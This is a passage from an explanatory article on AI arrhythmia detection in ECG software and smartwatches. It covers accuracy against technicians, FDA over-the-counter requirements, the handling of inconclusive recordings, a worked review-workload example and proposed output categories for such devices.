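The networks missed far fewer diagnoses than the technicians but raised more false critical alarms, about one for every 6 recordings compared with one for every 14. This seems better for most patients, because a physician can dismiss a false alarm after looking at a strip but may never see a missed arrhythmia. However, nearly three of every four alerts for ventricular tachycardia would be wrong.

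One network estimates, for every sample of the signal, whether a QRS complex is present and whether the signal is readable, and the software marks unreadable stretches as nondiagnostic. Medicalgorithmics also trained a separate network to judge long gaps between beats, using 11,670 strips of real pauses and 20,292 strips of noise or electrode failure. These are hard to tell apart because a loose electrode and a stopped heart both produce a flat line. The networks found every true pause of at least 3.5 seconds in the study sample, and 65.7% of the pauses they detected were real.

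Johnson and colleagues included unreadable strips in the sample and had the panels mark them, but the main article does not report accuracy on them separately. They also counted a missed diagnosis against one method only if the other method found the arrhythmia at least once in the recording. If both methods treated a stretch as noise, an arrhythmia in it counted against neither. The comparison between networks and technicians is still valid, but the true number of missed diagnoses could be higher for both.

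### What the US regulator requires

In the United States, ECG software sold without a prescription must meet conditions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set after Apple applied to market its ECG app in 2018. The FDA published them in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), and the rule still appeared in eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the federal regulations, in July 2026.

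The order names four risks: a poor signal that causes the software to miss an arrhythmia, users who rely too much on the result and fail to seek treatment, false negatives, and false positives. Manufacturers must show in clinical tests that the device can record an ECG good enough to display and analyse, and report its sensitivity together with either its specificity or the share of positive results that are right. Usability tests must show that people can interpret the output and understand when to seek care. The labelling must describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected.

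The order doesn't limit the number of inconclusive results, require manufacturers to report it, or say how to count these results when calculating sensitivity. A watch like the Withings one could therefore comply by reporting a sensitivity of either 0.963 or 0.770, depending on how they are counted. The approved use of Apple's app explicitly excludes unreadable recordings. Innolitics (2018), which publishes FDA device records, gives it as detecting AF or normal rhythm "on a classifiable waveform". The excluded recordings may be the ones that matter for a buyer with a fast heartbeat.

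Apple's later version separates some of the reasons for not classifying a rhythm. Innolitics' *K201525* (2020) lists the version's outputs as AF, normal rhythm, high heart rate, inconclusive and poor recording. These labels are a step towards telling users what to do next. The distinction matters because more than half of the "high heart rate" recordings that patients sent in the London trial were AF.

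### How much there is to read

The number of recordings that need a clinician depends on how common the disease is, how often the model answers and how often it is wrong. Let π be the share of people with AF, c₁ and c₀ the coverage among people with and without it, and s and f the sensitivity and specificity of the answers. The shares of all recordings that the model declines and flags are

declined = π(1 − c₁) + (1 − π)(1 − c₀)

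flagged = πc₁s + (1 − π)c₀(1 − f)

Suppose 10,000 people each send one recording, and 500 of them are in AF. The model classifies 70% of the recordings with AF and 86% of the others, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 98% on the recordings it classifies. It leaves 1,480 recordings unclassified and flags 499 as AF, of which 336 show AF and 163 do not.

Suppose experts can read all of the flagged recordings and 80% of the declined ones, and classify 95% of those they can read correctly, whether or not the person has AF. The table compares three policies. In the third, everyone with a declined recording makes one more, and the model gives a result for 60% of those without AF but only 40% of those with it, because a fast rhythm tends to persist.

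| Policy | Recordings for experts | AF confirmed, of 500 | People wrongly told they have AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flagged recordings only | 499 | 319 | 8 |
| Review flagged and declined recordings | 1,979 | 433 | 61 |
| Repeat declined recordings once, then review | 1,195 | 442 | 30 |

When experts also review the recordings the model could not read, they find 114 more people with AF, but their reading time rises from 17 hours to 66, at two minutes per recording. Repeating those recordings first cuts the time to 40 hours without losing any diagnoses.

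If experts' specificity on declined recordings were 80%, as in the Kardia Band study, instead of 95%, the second policy would produce 213 false diagnoses from these recordings alone, more than the 114 true ones. Clinicians should therefore confirm AF found this way with a 12-lead ECG or a patch recorder before prescribing blood thinners.

Even the second policy misses 67 people. No one can read the recordings of 30 of them, the model called 14 normal, and experts failed to recognise AF in the other 23. Under these assumptions, unreadable signal accounts for less than half of the remaining misses.

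A less skilled reviewer would make more wrong diagnoses than the table shows. The Israeli physicians misread 13.2% of normal recordings as AF. If the watch had also mislabelled all of those recordings, the physicians accepted 26% of its false alarms. At that rate, the 163 false alarms would lead to 43 wrong diagnoses instead of 8.

### Separate outputs for separate problems

A device could replace the single inconclusive result with instructions that fit the cause.

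| Output | When the software gives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recording | A lead has lost contact, or noise hides the QRS complexes | The user gets advice on posture and contact, and tries again |
| Unfamiliar pattern, review now | The beats are visible, but the heart rate is outside the tested range, the model is uncertain, or a detector finds the recording unlike the training data | A clinician receives the trace |
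| Answer | None of these applies | The user gets the result, and a clinician checks any suspected disease |

The criteria for requesting a repeat recording should be narrow. Many quality checks reject clean recordings of abnormal rhythms, so an irregular rhythm or an odd beat shape should never trigger a repeat by itself. When the software finds grounds for both a repeat and a review, review should take priority, because a missed arrhythmia can do far more harm than the few minutes lost to an unnecessary reading.

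Repeats also need a limit. After two failed attempts, the better next step is a clinician or a different recorder. The software should always keep the first recording, because an episode of AF can end while the patient is trying to get a cleaner trace, and the noisy original may be the only evidence of it. If the patient reports chest pain, fainting or trouble breathing, the software should tell them to seek urgent care, whatever the trace looks like.

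Detectors of unseen disease are still too weak to rely on for the "unfamiliar" output. Simple rules, such as a heart rate outside the tested range, will trigger much of this output at first. Adding classes for flutter, paced rhythms and extra beats would help more, because the model could then label these patterns instead of only flagging them as unfamiliar.

Recordings in this group should go to people who read single-lead ECGs often, since the Israeli physicians who were familiar with them made fewer errors, while seniority did not help. The reviewer should see why the software did not classify the recording, for example "heart rate 162", but should not see its best guess at the rhythm until they have entered their own reading.

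The follow-up also has to be in place before the device is used. Chen and colleagues argue that AI reading of ECGs is best used as decision support for a clinician, tied to defined tests and treatment. Their review includes a heart-attack alert that shortened the time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the blocked artery. The alert worked because a treatment team was ready to act on it.

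A developer should publish how often each output occurs, broken down by diagnosis, age, sex, pacemaker, device model and whether the person had symptoms. The diagnosis should come from a 12-lead ECG taken at the same time. The direction of any difference is hard to predict. Samsung's watch left 7 of 100 people with AF unclassified and 13 of 100 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. In the London trial, recordings with symptoms went unclassified almost three times as often as the rest.

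If a device declines 15% of one group and 10% of another, these tables need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is easy to reach for age or sex and feasible for AF. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome appeared in 1 in 472 recordings in the combined Chinese and PTB-XL data, so finding 680 cases at that rate would take about 320,000 recordings. For rare diseases, a developer can do better by deliberately collecting known cases and reporting the plain counts.

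Clinics should also check some of the answers that nobody reviews. Choosing the recordings that came closest to the threshold for AF would probably find more errors than choosing at random. In the worked example, the model calls 8,021 recordings normal and 14 of them show AF, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one of the 14. Choosing recordings near the threshold would still miss errors the model made with high confidence. To catch some of these, a clinic can look up patients who later had a stroke or a new diagnosis of AF and reread any of their recordings that the model called normal.
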